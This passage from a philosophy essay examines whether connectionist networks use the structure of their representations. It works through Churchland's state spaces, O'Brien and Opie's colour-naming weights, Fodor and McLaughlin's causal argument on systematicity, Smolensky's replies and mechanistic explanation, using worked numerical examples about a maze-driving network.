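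The results for faces were less favourable. Networks with 80 hidden units developed consistent arrangements of faces, though Townsend couldn't tell whether these matched human judgements of how alike two faces are. Networks with 5 to 25 hidden units sorted the photographs accurately but had no consistent arrangement. If a network can sort the photographs with any of several arrangements, the task may require only that the groups be kept apart. A match between the distances among the network's states and the similarities among faces would then be a by-product.

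### Only one state at a time

Unlike the points on a street map, the points that make up Churchland's map never exist together, because Cottrell's network can be in only one state at a time. A researcher can record the states one by one and plot them on one diagram, but the network has no access to the diagram. O'Brien and Opie call the structure of such a set of states *diachronic*, or spread over time, as opposed to *synchronic* structure, which is all present at one time.

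Simms concludes that these relations can't guide the network. A state has effects through its own activity levels, and the units that receive it respond to those levels without comparing them with those of other possible states. The relations describe how the network uses its states, but the network doesn't use the relations themselves. In the autobot, by contrast, the car's wheels follow a slit that has the structure of the route. Simms wants what the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson call effective syntax, which is structure that itself plays a causal role.

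NETtalk illustrates his point. It pronounces vowels well, and a researcher can see the group of vowel states on a diagram. But as Simms reports, Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith pointed out that the network can't count the vowels in a word. It can't apply the category "vowel" to any task except pronunciation.

A defender of state spaces could reply that a dot on a map of Australia has no useful structure either, and represents Perth only because of its place on the map. Simms accepts this about the dot but denies that the comparison helps when a single state is supposed to represent something with parts, such as a sentence. The dot doesn't have to show Perth's streets, but a state that represents "John loves Michael" has to represent who loves whom.

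The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman provided a harder case for Simms. He trained recurrent networks to predict the next word of a sentence, starting with simple sentences and later adding ones with relative clauses, such as "who chases dogs". After training, nouns and verbs produced states in different regions of the space, and a noun produced a different state as a subject than as an object. Sentences with similar structures also produced similar paths through the space. The order of training seems to have mattered because a network that already distinguished nouns from verbs and singular from plural could use these distinctions to learn agreement across a clause.

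Simms admits that it is hard to explain this success without supposing that the network represents grammar somewhere. He still denies that the regions represent it, since no state has a part that means "noun". He borrows William Ramsey's distinction between responding and representing. A stomach responds similarly to similar meals, but few people would say that it represents their similarity.

Part of this objection would also count against the card, because the autobot's pin meets the slit one stretch at a time. Happening in sequence therefore can't be what disqualifies the network's states. The important difference is that the right notch is already on the card while the pin is in the left one, whereas the maze-driving network's fifth state doesn't exist yet when the network is in its third.

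The objection is also stronger against NETtalk than against a recurrent network. NETtalk's successive states don't produce one another, so the distances between them are just facts about how the network sorts its inputs. In the maze-driving network, each state helps to cause the next, much as activity in one of a rat's place cells tends to set off activity in its neighbour. The way states produce one another is therefore part of how the car gets to the exit. But each state produces the next only because of the four weights between the hidden units, which are present throughout the journey.

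### Weights as the map

O'Brien and Opie accept that a network's hidden states collectively resemble its subject matter, but they regard these states as products of the processing rather than what drives it. If the structure of a representation is to explain how the network gets its answers, it has to be in something that acts on the input, so they look for the map in the weights.

Their example is a network that Aarre Laakso and Cottrell designed to name colours. Its input is a reflectance spectrum, which records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. The network has 61 input units for wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 5, three hidden units, and five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Laakso and Cottrell trained it on 523 spectra from coloured cards, and it named more than 90% correctly.

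O'Brien and Opie first trained 20 networks of this type from different starting weights and compared the resulting weights in all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered randomly around zero. Since networks that performed the same task had such different weights, the weights as a whole could hardly correspond to colours in a simple way.

O'Brien and Opie then looked at smaller groups of weights. A *fan-in* is the list of weights on all the connections into one hidden unit, so each fan-in in this network has 61 numbers. They trained further networks on about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue. For a typical network, they plotted the three fan-ins beside the average spectra of the three colours. One fan-in had much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the other two were similar to the averages for green and blue.

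This resemblance affects what the network does. A hidden unit's weighted sum tends to be large when the input has high values where the weights do. A simplified example has only three wavelengths, for blue, green and red light. If a hidden unit has the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a red card with the spectrum 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 gives it a sum of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.72, or 0.77. A blue card with the spectrum 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives it a sum of only 0.21. The weights filter for red because they are shaped like the spectrum of something red.

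Simms thinks this fits the autobot well. Contact between the card and the steering axle produces the car's next movement without a separate lookup step, and passing an input through the weights likewise produces a hidden state automatically. He suggests regarding that state as the result of applying the map to the input, which would mean that Churchland mistook such results for the map itself.

O'Brien and Opie's match is much less clear in other networks. Townsend points out that they published only one example, a network that happened to have one hidden unit for each colour. He trained networks on all five colours. With five hidden units, some fan-ins partly resembled an average spectrum and others did not. With two, three, four or 25 hidden units, he found no clear resemblance, and some fan-ins had erratic shapes that were hard to connect with any aspect of the task. He suggests that the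 shapes of the average spectra may be spread across several fan-ins in complicated combinations.

A little algebra shows why this could happen. Suppose the hidden units simply pass on their sums, and let $W$ be the grid of weights into them and $V$ the grid of weights out of them. For an input $s$, the output units receive $VWs$. If $A$ is any grid of numbers that has an inverse, then

$$VWs = (VA^{-1})(AW)s$$

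A network with the fan-ins $AW$ therefore gives the same outputs as one with the fan-ins $W$, as long as its next layer undoes the mixing. The first network's fan-ins might look like red, green and blue spectra, while the second's have no recognizable pattern. Real hidden units usually adjust their sums in a way that rules out most such exchanges, but the example shows that good performance doesn't require weights that visibly match the subject matter. O'Brien and Opie have shown that weights can resemble a network's subject matter and work because of that resemblance, but Townsend's results are a reason not to assume this about other networks.

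### Pieces of knowledge, reflexes and allergies

O'Brien and Opie were replying to a 1997 paper by Ramsey, which they quote at length. Ramsey contrasts weights with the rules in a classical program. Such a program has separate structures for separate stages of the computation, so a programmer can find the line that makes the car turn left. In a trained network, all the know-how is superimposed on all the weights. Some weights may contribute more than others to a particular answer, but Ramsey denies that any weight encodes a particular command. He sees no explanatory benefit in calling the weights representations.

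The maze-driving network partly supports him. The four weights between its hidden units act at every step. If we halve the first of them, from $x$ to itself, the network misses both turns and gives eight forward commands. If we change all four so that the point moves 30 degrees at each step instead of 45, the first corridor becomes 3 m long and the second 2 m. None of these weights controls only one corridor, whereas someone could lengthen a single straight on the card without changing the others. The output weights are more like the card, since setting the left unit's two weights to zero removes the left turn and leaves the right one. But if the route had several left turns, the same two weights would have to help produce all of them.

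The philosopher John Haugeland had raised a more general doubt in an essay on kinds of representation. According to The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, he asked whether distributed representation is a distinct kind, alongside sentences and pictures. Simms quotes him asking why we shouldn't treat a system's know-how as a complex disposition, "no more representational than a reflex or an allergy". Someone with hay fever reliably reacts to pollen, for example, but we don't explain the reaction by saying that the immune system represents pollen.

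Haugeland offered a partial answer using the example of a friend's face. No two views of the face are exactly alike, and none shows everything that makes it recognisable. People still recognise their friends, so something in the perceiver must be adjusted to a feature of the world that is never fully in view. Haugeland was willing to call whatever contains this ability a representation of the feature. The weights of a face network would qualify as a representation, and so would the fan-in that matches the average red spectrum, since no single card need have exactly that spectrum.

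This distinguishes weights from a simple reflex, which depends on a stimulus that is present. It less clearly distinguishes them from an allergy, because an immune system can also respond to many slightly different molecules through a shared feature. Simms adds that Haugeland may have been describing something that stands in for the face without resembling it. If so, his answer would make weights representations but not maps.

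Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, rejects the idea that a system represents knowledge just by being disposed to behave appropriately. According to Grush (2008), reviewing *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey's reason is that nearly everything has dispositions, so nearly everything would represent something, and we lose nothing by speaking of dispositions instead. Grush agrees with much of this but denies that it shows that networks lack representations. Classical programs have tacit knowledge too, and systems that aren't classical programs can contain working models of things. Whether weights form such a model depends on the network.

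Ramsey's own standard allows this. In *Demands on a representational theory*, another chapter of the same book, he sets the job description challenge: anyone who calls part of a system a representation must explain how it functions as one. He compares this with calling an organ a pump. If we know only that the organ absorbs a chemical, it sounds more like a sponge. O'Brien and Opie can meet the challenge for their colour network, because the resemblance between a fan-in and a spectrum explains why red cards activate one hidden unit and blue cards another. If a network's weights do not resemble anything outside it in this way, Ramsey's description of them as dispositions seems adequate.

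Simms has a different reply to the complaint that weights don't separate into pieces of knowledge. He says the complaint would be fair if weights were supposed to be a list of instructions, but he compares them to a map, which represents a region rather than the steps of a journey and works as a whole. He is right that a map needn't contain a part for each step of a task, but he exaggerates in saying that nobody can use only part of one. A walker with half of a torn street map can still find the station if that half shows it. The autobot's card is even easier to divide, since its stretches work separately.

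### How far the weights resemble the card

Like the slit, the weights are present the whole time and help produce the behaviour directly. The network's current state corresponds to the card's position in the car, which determines what the car does at that moment.

The resemblance in structure varies from network to network, and in O'Brien and Opie's example it is close. Each of the 61 weights in a fan-in corresponds to one wavelength, and the sizes of the weights follow the strength of reflection across the wavelengths. This structure is explicit, with identifiable parts, but it is the structure of a typical red surface, not of a sequence of events.

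In the maze-driving network, the left output unit's weights are −0.38 and 0.92, exactly the activities in the state that triggers the left turn. This match is why the unit switches on at the right step. But that state doesn't resemble a left turn or anything else in the maze, so a close match between weights and the activity they receive isn't enough to make the weights a map of the outside world.

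The four weights between the hidden units don't have a separate part for each corridor either. We can still recover the whole route from the weights by starting with the state (0.92, 0.38), calculating each new state and noting the command it gives. The same procedure would work for any network built to this design, given its starting state. By the definition used for Gödel numbers, the weights and the starting state together have the structure of the route implicitly. Unlike the number 1944, the maze-driving network doesn't need a separate decoding step before it can be used, because the calculation that recovers the route is the same one that drives the car.

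## The argument that implicit parts cannot be causes

A mathematician can recover the maze-driving network's whole route from its weights and starting state, but this doesn't show that the route's structure affects the car. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991; first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that constituents can't have effects if a network's states encode them without containing them. They were replying to Smolensky, but Tetzlaff points out that their argument applies to every representation that doesn't contain its constituents.

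### What the constituents were meant to explain

Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation of systematicity, such as the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Aydede's *Language of Thought* distinguishes this from the systematicity of inference, which means, for example, that anyone who can infer A from "A and B" can also infer "A and B" from "A and B and C". The classical explanation is that a mind builds both thoughts about John and Mary from the same symbols. If brain damage left someone able to think only one of them, Tetzlaff notes, classicists could treat the case as an exception to a law that normally holds.

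*On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) argues that language, the usual model for systematic thought, isn't systematic. We can say "John put his gear down" but not "John put his gear", and "John stowed his gear" but not "John stowed his gear down". If verbs were interchangeable, all four sentences would be grammatical. A defender of systematicity can assign "put" and "stow" to different categories, but if every failure creates a new category, the claim that words of one category are interchangeable becomes true by definition. The paper raises similar doubts about thought. Still, a theory of the mind has to explain why people can so easily swap John and Mary in a thought.

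In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If their networks can't explain systematicity, they don't have an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If their networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, they don't have an alternative to the language of thought theory.

### An argument from absence

The causal argument has three premises and a conclusion:

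- A system uses the structure of a representation only if the structure helps to cause what the system does.
- Only things that are actually present can cause anything.
- A classical representation contains its constituents whenever it occurs, whereas an activation state can encode constituents that don't occur anywhere in the network.
- So constituents that an activation state only encodes cause nothing, and mentioning them doesn't explain how the network uses structure.

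Aydede quotes Fodor and McLaughlin as saying it would be "a miracle" if a vector's effects depended on constituents that aren't there. Fodor again rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). Simms quotes a short version of the argument from Fodor's 1998 book: "merely counterfactual causes don't have any actual causal effects".

The numeral 1944 shows why the argument is attractive. The numeral encodes a 3 and a 5, but neither digit appears in what the machine reads. If the machine responds correctly to "not P", its designer may have had the 3 and the 5 in mind, but neither caused anything inside the machine.

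### Explaining without causes

Smolensky questions whether a good explanation has to name causes. His example is the Visa Box, a device that works out a restaurant bill. The user enters a subtotal that already includes tax, the tax rate $x$ and the tip rate $p$, both in per cent. The tip applies only to the food, so most people would first work out the price of the food. The box never does this. It multiplies the subtotal by

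$$\frac{100 + x + p}{100 + x}$$

Suppose the food costs $50, the tax is 8% and the tip is 20%. The subtotal is $54, and the box multiplies it by 128/108 to get $64. This is correct, since $50 of food, $4 of tax and a $10 tip come to $64. The box never calculates the $50, but we need the price of the food to explain why its method gives the right answer.

The network that reverses a two-turn route in a single step is similar. To design its weights, Smolensky would begin with grids of weights for separate operations, such as taking out the first turn or putting a turn in second place. He would then combine them into one grid:

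$$W = W_{\text{put first}}\,W_{\text{take second}} + W_{\text{put second}}\,W_{\text{take first}}$$

The network only ever applies $W$, but we still have to mention the turns to explain why $W$ reverses every route.

Tetzlaff accepts this kind of explanation for the Visa Box but not for systematicity, where he thinks it shows only how to rig a network to behave as a classical system does by nature. He also reports Fodor's objection that matching vectors one to one with classical structures doesn't give the vectors those structures' explanatory power. But Smolensky has not refuted the causal premise, because he explained why a calculation is correct, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin asked what makes the system behave as it does.

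### Chords and a tow rope

Smolensky also suggests that a vector's constituents might be like the notes in a chord. The notes reach the ear as a single pattern of air pressure, but a listener can pick out each one. Horgan and Tienson give the example of a chord recorded on a single track of magnetic tape. The tape holds one magnetic pattern, but the right equipment can recover every note from it.

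Fodor and McLaughlin reply that the patterns the separate notes would have left aren't on the tape, so those patterns can't affect the equipment. Tetzlaff agrees. The recording carries information about the notes, but a code number for each chord could carry that information too, without containing anything that stands for an individual note.

He treats sound in air differently. Sound waves pass through each other unchanged, so he thinks all the waves in a chord are really present when it reaches the ear. A vector's constituents, however, may never have occurred. If they did occur whenever the vector did, Tetzlaff argues, the vector would be a classical representation. The same reasoning would apply to the weights, because $W$ is a combination of weights for the steps of a classical program. The network would then be running all the program's steps at once. So if Smolensky extends the comparison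 with sound to give the constituents effects, he loses his alternative to classicism.

Tetzlaff's contrast is less clear when the chord comes from one loudspeaker. The cone makes a single complicated movement, and the wave it produces can be divided into the three notes or into countless other sets of waves. The listener hears the three notes partly because different places along a membrane in the inner ear respond best to different frequencies, so the ear helps determine which of the possible components matter.

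Forces are a simpler case. Suppose a horse on a towpath pulls a barge with a force of 1,000 newtons along a rope at 30 degrees to the canal. An engineer can resolve this pull into components of 866 newtons along the canal and 500 newtons towards the bank, or into components to the north and east. There is only one rope and one pull, but the component along the canal determines how quickly the barge speeds up, because the rudder and the water keep the barge from moving sideways.

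The component along the canal is a property of the actual pull on the barge, not a second, absent pull. So we can explain the barge's motion by this component and still accept that only present things have effects. For a network, we should then ask whether an encoded constituent corresponds to some property of the activation state, and whether the network responds to that property.

### Tests for a cause

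The philosopher Robert Matthews tried to defend vector constituents using two of Fodor's own criteria. The first is that a science is committed to the existence of whatever its explanations require. The second is that a science is committed to a property having causal power if, under one of its laws, an event with that property is enough to cause an event of another kind in the right conditions. A sail's airfoil shape meets the second criterion. Matthews thought that vector constituents meet both, since Smolensky can't explain his networks without them.

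Tetzlaff replies that implicit constituents appear in the explanation only as terms in the algebra. The vector for a left turn appears in the derivation of $W$, but the derivation would be just as sound if that vector never occurred in the network. The derivation contains mathematical relations but no law about what happens when a constituent occurs.

Other connectionists appeal to a vector's history. They argue that if a network can produce a complex vector only from its constituents, the constituents are among the causes of whatever the vector does later. Tetzlaff answers that a vector with the same activity levels would have the same effects even if it had arisen by accident. He is right, and the same is true of an autobot card that fits its maze by luck.

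Horgan and Tienson concede that absent constituents have no effects, but claim that the *fact* that a vector has a certain constituent can have effects if the vector carries information about it.

Tetzlaff answers that a vector has a given constituent only under the theorist's scheme for translating symbol structures into vectors, so two vectors that share a constituent need not share any physical property. He compares having a constituent to being within 200 yards of a school, which nobody would expect a computer to detect from a symbol. He argues that a system can respond to such a fact only if something physical in the system represents it. If the vector had to represent its own constituents, it would need further constituents to do so, and then something to represent those. This can't continue forever, because a vector has only finitely many numbers. He concludes that the network doesn't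 use the information about constituents, although people do when they design or study it.

He grants that vectors *encode* their constituents, and this is enough to raise a problem for his argument. In the four-unit network where every unit helps to encode both turns, take the activity $a$ of the top-left unit and the activity $b$ of the top-right unit, and work out $0.6a + 0.8b$:

| Route | $a$ | $b$ | $0.6a + 0.8b$ |
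|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| left, right | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| right, right | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Suppose an output unit has connections with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 from these two units, and switches on when the weighted sum of their activations is above 0.7. The sum is 0.8 if the first turn is a left and 0.6 if it is a right, whatever the second turn is. So the output unit switches on for exactly the routes that begin with a left turn, and it could steer the car.

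The sum is a physical property of the whole state, although no single unit has it. In the same way, a weighbridge responds to a lorry's total weight, not to the weight of any one crate. The sum also meets Fodor's criterion for causal power, because a value above 0.7 is enough to switch on the output unit. The unit can switch on without anything in the network representing the fact that the route starts with a left turn.

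Tetzlaff could object that the output unit responds to a number, and that only the theorist connects the number with a left turn. But the same objection applies to the autobot, whose pin responds to the shape of a notch that stands for a left turn because of the linkage and the maze. If the notch can still explain the turn, the sum should be able to explain it too.

Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the left turn is not a *part* of the activation state, but it doesn't follow that what encodes the left turn is not a *cause*. That would follow only if constituents had to be physically present as parts to affect a system, and the output unit is a counterexample.

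Tetzlaff is right that the property is different in each position. The network must compute $0.8a - 0.6b$ to detect whether the second turn is a left, and this takes different weights. Routes with a left turn share no simple physical property. On the card, a left notch has the same shape in every position, so one pin can follow all of them. This is a real advantage of explicit parts. A network that has learnt to respond to John as the lover may have to learn separately to respond to John as the beloved.

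### Syntax without joined parts

Fodor and McLaughlin also said that Smolensky confused representing syntactic structure with having it. In their view, his vectors only represent it, much as the phrase "a long word" describes length without being a long word.

Aydede rejects this accusation. He points out that a logical system doesn't depend on any particular notation. It has some basic sentences and some operations, such as the one that forms a conjunction from any two sentences. A notation must give different sentences different symbols, and a mechanical procedure must be able to recover from each symbol the operation and sentences used to form it. Writing the symbols side by side is a practical way to meet these conditions, but Gödel numbers meet them too. Aydede concludes that if a written conjunction has syntactic structure, so does its Gödel number.

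A notation on paper doesn't do anything, so Aydede next considers how syntax has effects. Fodor had compared the syntax of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it can open. Aydede observes that this comparison doesn't require a symbol to contain its constituents. The symbol needs physical properties that encode its structure, and the system needs processes that respond to those properties. He thinks a vector's activity levels could be its shape in this sense. His main example is Chalmers' network, which turned active sentences into passive ones without decoding them first.

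A process that responds to structure has to identify the parts of conjunctions and disjunctions as well as tell the two apart. To infer B from "A or B" and "not A", for example, a system has to check that the sentence negated in the second premise is one of the alternatives in the first. It can compare the two A's directly if they are written symbols, but in vectors A may contribute different patterns to the disjunction and the negation. Aydede doesn't know whether a network could make this comparison reliably for long and varied sentences without first extracting their parts. He regards this as an empirical question, and says that Fodor and McLaughlin assume the answer is no.

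If the answer is yes, Aydede thinks such networks would have a new kind of language of thought. He argues that the historical arguments for a language of thought require representations with syntax and processes that are causally sensitive to it, but don't require the parts to be physically joined. He concludes that Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong to insist on joined parts, and that Smolensky was wrong to present his networks as rivals to the language of thought. Tetzlaff would call only the joined kind classical. That disagreement is partly about terminology, since Aydede's broader use of "syntax" doesn't put any parts into the vector, but his point about causes doesn't depend on the word.

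### A parser that unpacks sentences

Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, propose describing cognition with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. They hold that a network can have effective syntax, meaning structure that plays a causal role, without parts and wholes. One of their examples is a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences.

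Berg (1992), in *A Connectionist Parser with Recursive Sentence Structure and Lexical Disambiguation*, built a parser on the same principle as Pollack's RAAM. As the words come in, one group of hidden units comes to encode a phrase and then the whole sentence. The network recovers the structure by decoding the hidden state into four groups of output units: one for the *head* (the main word of a phrase), one for the *specifier* (such as "the" in "the corridor"), and two for *complements* (phrases that complete the meaning of the head).

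Suppose the sentence contains the phrase "turned into the corridor". The network splits the pattern for this phrase into a head, "turned", and a complement, "into the corridor". It copies the complement's pattern back into the hidden units, splits it into "into" and "the corridor", then does the same with "the corridor". Eventually every word appears in the group for heads or the group for specifiers. Berg reports an error rate of a few per cent for sentences with phrases nested ten or more deep, and says this performance generalises well.

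Horgan and Tienson picture the network's possible states as points on a landscape, with the weights determining where the network goes from each point. Training shapes the landscape and also places sentences and phrases on it, so that the point for a sentence leads to the points for its phrases. In their view, these relations among the points are the network's syntax.

Simms objects that this makes structure a disposition. The state is disposed to unpack in a certain way, and Horgan and Tienson call that disposition its structure. Simms expects Fodor to reply that a thing's dispositions come from its structure, as a key's ability to open a door comes from its shape.

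The objection is fair given their wording, but the parser still shows that the hidden state has a causal role. The same weights unpack "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", so the weights can't explain why the two results differ. The two hidden states must differ physically, and this difference must determine which animal is the chaser in each result.

The parser is weaker evidence than Chalmers' network that a network can use implicit structure directly, because it takes sentences apart and ends with a separate pattern for each word. Aydede describes a general agreement that a network counts as a language-of-thought model if it has to unpack its representations before using them.

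### Structure that depends on use

A different objection, based on Cummins' explanatory constraint, would apply even if implicit structure had effects. The constraint rules out circular definitions of representation. Suppose we say that a state encodes "left then right" *because* the network turns left and then right when it is in that state. If we then use the encoded structure to explain the two turns, we are saying only that the network makes these turns because it makes them.

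Simms raises this problem for Millikan before he turns to Horgan and Tienson. Millikan thinks a system can get new information by laying one inner map over another that shares an element with it. She doubts that the brain recognises shared elements by their shape. Two tokens might belong to the same type because of how the system reads them, for instance if it is wired so that one lights up whenever the other does. Simms replies that something about the two maps must determine where they match. If laying one junction over another is what *makes* them the same junction, the fact that they are the same can't explain why the system put them together.

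The notch in the card and the linkage together explain the turn, and we can describe both without mentioning the turn. The shape of the slit doesn't depend on the linkage, so we can take the card out and measure how far along the notch is and how far it goes to the side. A notch to the left stands for a left turn only in a car with the ordinary linkage, so the card seems open to the same objection. But the explanation would be circular only if we said that the car turns left because the notch *means* "left", and then defined meaning "left" as making the car turn left.

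We can defend the four-unit network in the same way. Its activity levels and weights exist before the output unit switches on, and we can measure them without knowing what the car will do. So explaining the left turn by the sum of 0.8 doesn't assume the left turn.

However, the card explains more on its own than the activation state does, because its slit has separate bends even when the card is on a shelf. The activation state (1, 0, 0, 1) divides into a first turn and a second turn only once we specify the weights that process it, so the implicit structure belongs to the state and the weights together. Such structure can still help explain behavior. A key opens a door because its notches match the pins in the lock, and this match belongs to the key and the lock together.

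Aydede's account of syntax helps to explain why the circle seems like such a serious problem. He notices that people often say both that a symbol's syntax determines how the system uses it and that how the system uses it determines its syntax. Both claims can be true if "syntax" has two senses. A symbol counts as a conjunction because of its role in the system, but its effects on a particular occasion depend on the physical features that give it this role. In the same way, a key is the front-door key because it opens the front door, but it opens the door because of its shape.

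Another way to avoid the circularity is to identify a state's structure with its position in state space. That position is the state's list of activity levels, which doesn't depend on what the network does next. Aydede suggests that a RAAM encodes sentences of the same form as states in the same region, and that Chalmers' second network learnt to treat states from one region alike. Van Gelder likewise argued that states encoding similar structures are close together, and that a network's behaviour depends on the position of its current state.

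This avoids the circle, but position alone doesn't give us enough structure. The state (1, 0, 0, 1) has one position but encodes either of two routes, depending on the weights. Closeness between states is also an unreliable guide to similarity of structure. Tetzlaff cites a study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in which networks learnt to predict how strings of symbols would continue under a simple grammar. In the smaller networks, similarly structured strings had nearby states, but this match weakened as the networks got bigger. A network evidently doesn't need to keep similar structures close together to handle them well.

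### Possible or necessary

Towards the end of their paper, Fodor and McLaughlin consider whether Smolensky could build a network that responds to constituents without making them explicit. Aydede quotes their answer that *perhaps* he could. This is a large concession, since they had said that such sensitivity would be a miracle. They then return to the complaint that nothing about networks makes systematicity *necessary*, since one could just as easily wire a network so that it can represent John's loving Mary only when it can represent an unrelated fact, such as Paris being north of Rome.

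Aydede, following Chalmers, replies that this argument would also count against networks that implement classical systems. Fodor and McLaughlin accept that a network can do this, and someone could have wired that network differently too. Once a network has the right wiring, it is systematic. How brains came to have such wiring is a question for evolutionary theory or developmental psychology. Tetzlaff, like Goodale and Mascarenhas, still sees a difference, because only the classical system is systematic by default.

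Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, also thinks the connectionists never met the challenge. In his view, Fodor and his allies asked for new principles of explanation, but connectionists kept offering new models. Even when a model behaved systematically, the explanation seemed to depend on John, Mary and loving rather than on vectors and learning rules. He adds that no single reply satisfies most connectionists.

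This is the strongest part of Fodor and McLaughlin's case, but it concerns why minds in general are systematic. It doesn't show that implicit structure has no effects in a network that has it. The slit in the autobot's card steers the car, even though nothing about cardboard makes a slit likely to match the route through a maze and we need some other explanation of why this one does.

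## What a mechanical explanation of using structure requires

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" broadly, and Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, warn against limiting the word to things that push and pull. The structure in a network's activation states could therefore be part of a mechanical explanation, even though nothing in a network pushes anything the way the autobot's card pushes a pin to steer.

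### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation matters because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in the right order.

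A complete explanation has no gaps between its steps. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow we can't explain is a gap.

The autobot has a mechanism in this sense, and so does the maze-driving network. The network's entities are units and connections, and its activities are sending, weighting and adding signals. We can follow every step from the starting state to the last command. But if we say only that a state encodes a left turn and *therefore* the car turns left, we leave out a step. We also have to say which unit takes the state as input, and with what weights.

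So a network has a mechanism, and the dispute is over whether a description of that mechanism should include the structure of the route. The definition alone doesn't settle this. Machamer and colleagues developed it for molecular biology and neurobiology and leave open whether it suits cognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who study mechanisms mostly avoid giving strict necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism.

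The philosopher William Bechtel, in work with Robert Richardson, identified two assumptions that guide scientists' search for mechanisms. *Decomposition* assumes that a system does something complicated by carrying out simpler tasks, and *localisation* assumes that its components perform those tasks. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* gives the example of fermentation. Biochemists proposed a chain of reactions, then looked for evidence that each one occurs in living cells, for instance by blocking a reaction and checking whether the substance it normally uses up accumulated. They could do this without knowing which enzyme was responsible. Either assumption can turn out to be false, but scientists make progress by acting as if both were true.

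### Changing the part and changing the whole

Blocking a reaction is an *intervention*, a concept central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second only through the first. If someone moves the autobot's left notch but also bends the card, and the car then goes off course, we can't tell whether the notch or the bend was responsible.

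Craver later proposed a test, called *mutual manipulability*, for whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for something the system does. Changing what the part does must change what the whole does, and vice versa. If we hold the autobot's tie rods still, the car can't turn. If we stop the car after 1 m, the tie rods never move, because the left notch hasn't reached the pin. The squeal of the tyres stops when the car stops, but it fails the test because muffling it doesn't affect the route.

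The result depends on how we describe what the whole does. The battery passes if we want to explain why the car moves at all, since removing it stops the car and driving the car drains it. But the battery doesn't help explain why the car turns left after 2 m instead of 3 m. For that we need something we could change to alter the route, such as the position of the notch.

### A steam engine without a calculator

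Some cognitive scientists prefer to explain a system's behaviour with equations that describe how it changes over time, rather than by identifying its parts. Their favourite example is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

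If light arms of length $l$ hinge on the spindle, and the spindle turns steadily at $\Omega$ radians per second, they settle at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 cm long hang at about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 59 degrees when it makes 76. This law would hold just as well if nobody had connected the arms to a valve, so it doesn't explain how the governor keeps the speed steady.

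Van Gelder, who had argued that networks compose their representations differently from symbol systems, later used Watt's governor to argue that a system can control something without representing it. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary computational one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor has no part that compares or calculates anything. Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle lags behind whenever the speed is changing, and the arms and the engine continuously influence each other. He thought this relationship was too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

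Bechtel replies that a representation can lag behind what it represents and can also influence it. The angle of the arms stands for the flywheel's speed because the valve uses it that way. Watt added the arms to turn the speed, which couldn't work the valve directly, into an angle that a linkage can use.

The governor also has a mechanism. As Bechtel (1997) points out in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, its flywheel, arms and valve do different jobs, though none of these jobs is on the computational governor's list. Someone who used that list to look for a part that compares speeds would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the governor had no working parts. We have to find out what the parts do and then relate this to what the whole governor achieves.

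Likewise, a network's mechanism for thinking that John loves Mary might have no part for John or for Mary. Fodor and McLaughlin expected such a mechanism to have a part for each, but that is only one way to divide up the task.

However, some explanations use equations without describing a mechanism. Bechtel discusses a model of decision-making by James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer whose equations relate quantities such as how much a person values an outcome and how much they attend to it. These quantities describe the decision rather than parts that act on one another. Bechtel compares such models with the *covering-law* view of explanation, on which we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the conditions at the time. He thinks covering-law and mechanistic explanations complement each other, since the first describes a regularity and the second describes how a system produces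 it. Zednik (2011) adds that the mathematics of dynamical systems can describe mechanisms as well as laws.

Horgan and Tienson's landscape of possible states is a set of laws if it specifies only where the network goes from each point. It becomes part of a mechanical explanation once we add how the network's units and weights produce those changes.

### Three standards for using structure

Elman's word-predicting network shows that localisation need not involve finding a separate part. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a plural verb such as "feed", so it had somehow retained the information that the subject was plural. Its 70 hidden units were too many for Elman to interpret individually, so he used a statistical method to find the directions in which their states varied most. Some of these directions distinguished "boys hear boy" from "boy hears boys". Bechtel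 counts this as localisation, although no component is dedicated to making verbs agree. He says that these differences in state "presumably" account for the network's performance.

That "presumably" matters, because finding a difference among the states isn't the same as showing that the network uses it. We can distinguish three standards for claiming that a system uses the structure of a representation, each harder to meet than the last:

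- **Decoding.** A general procedure recovers the structure from the vehicle.
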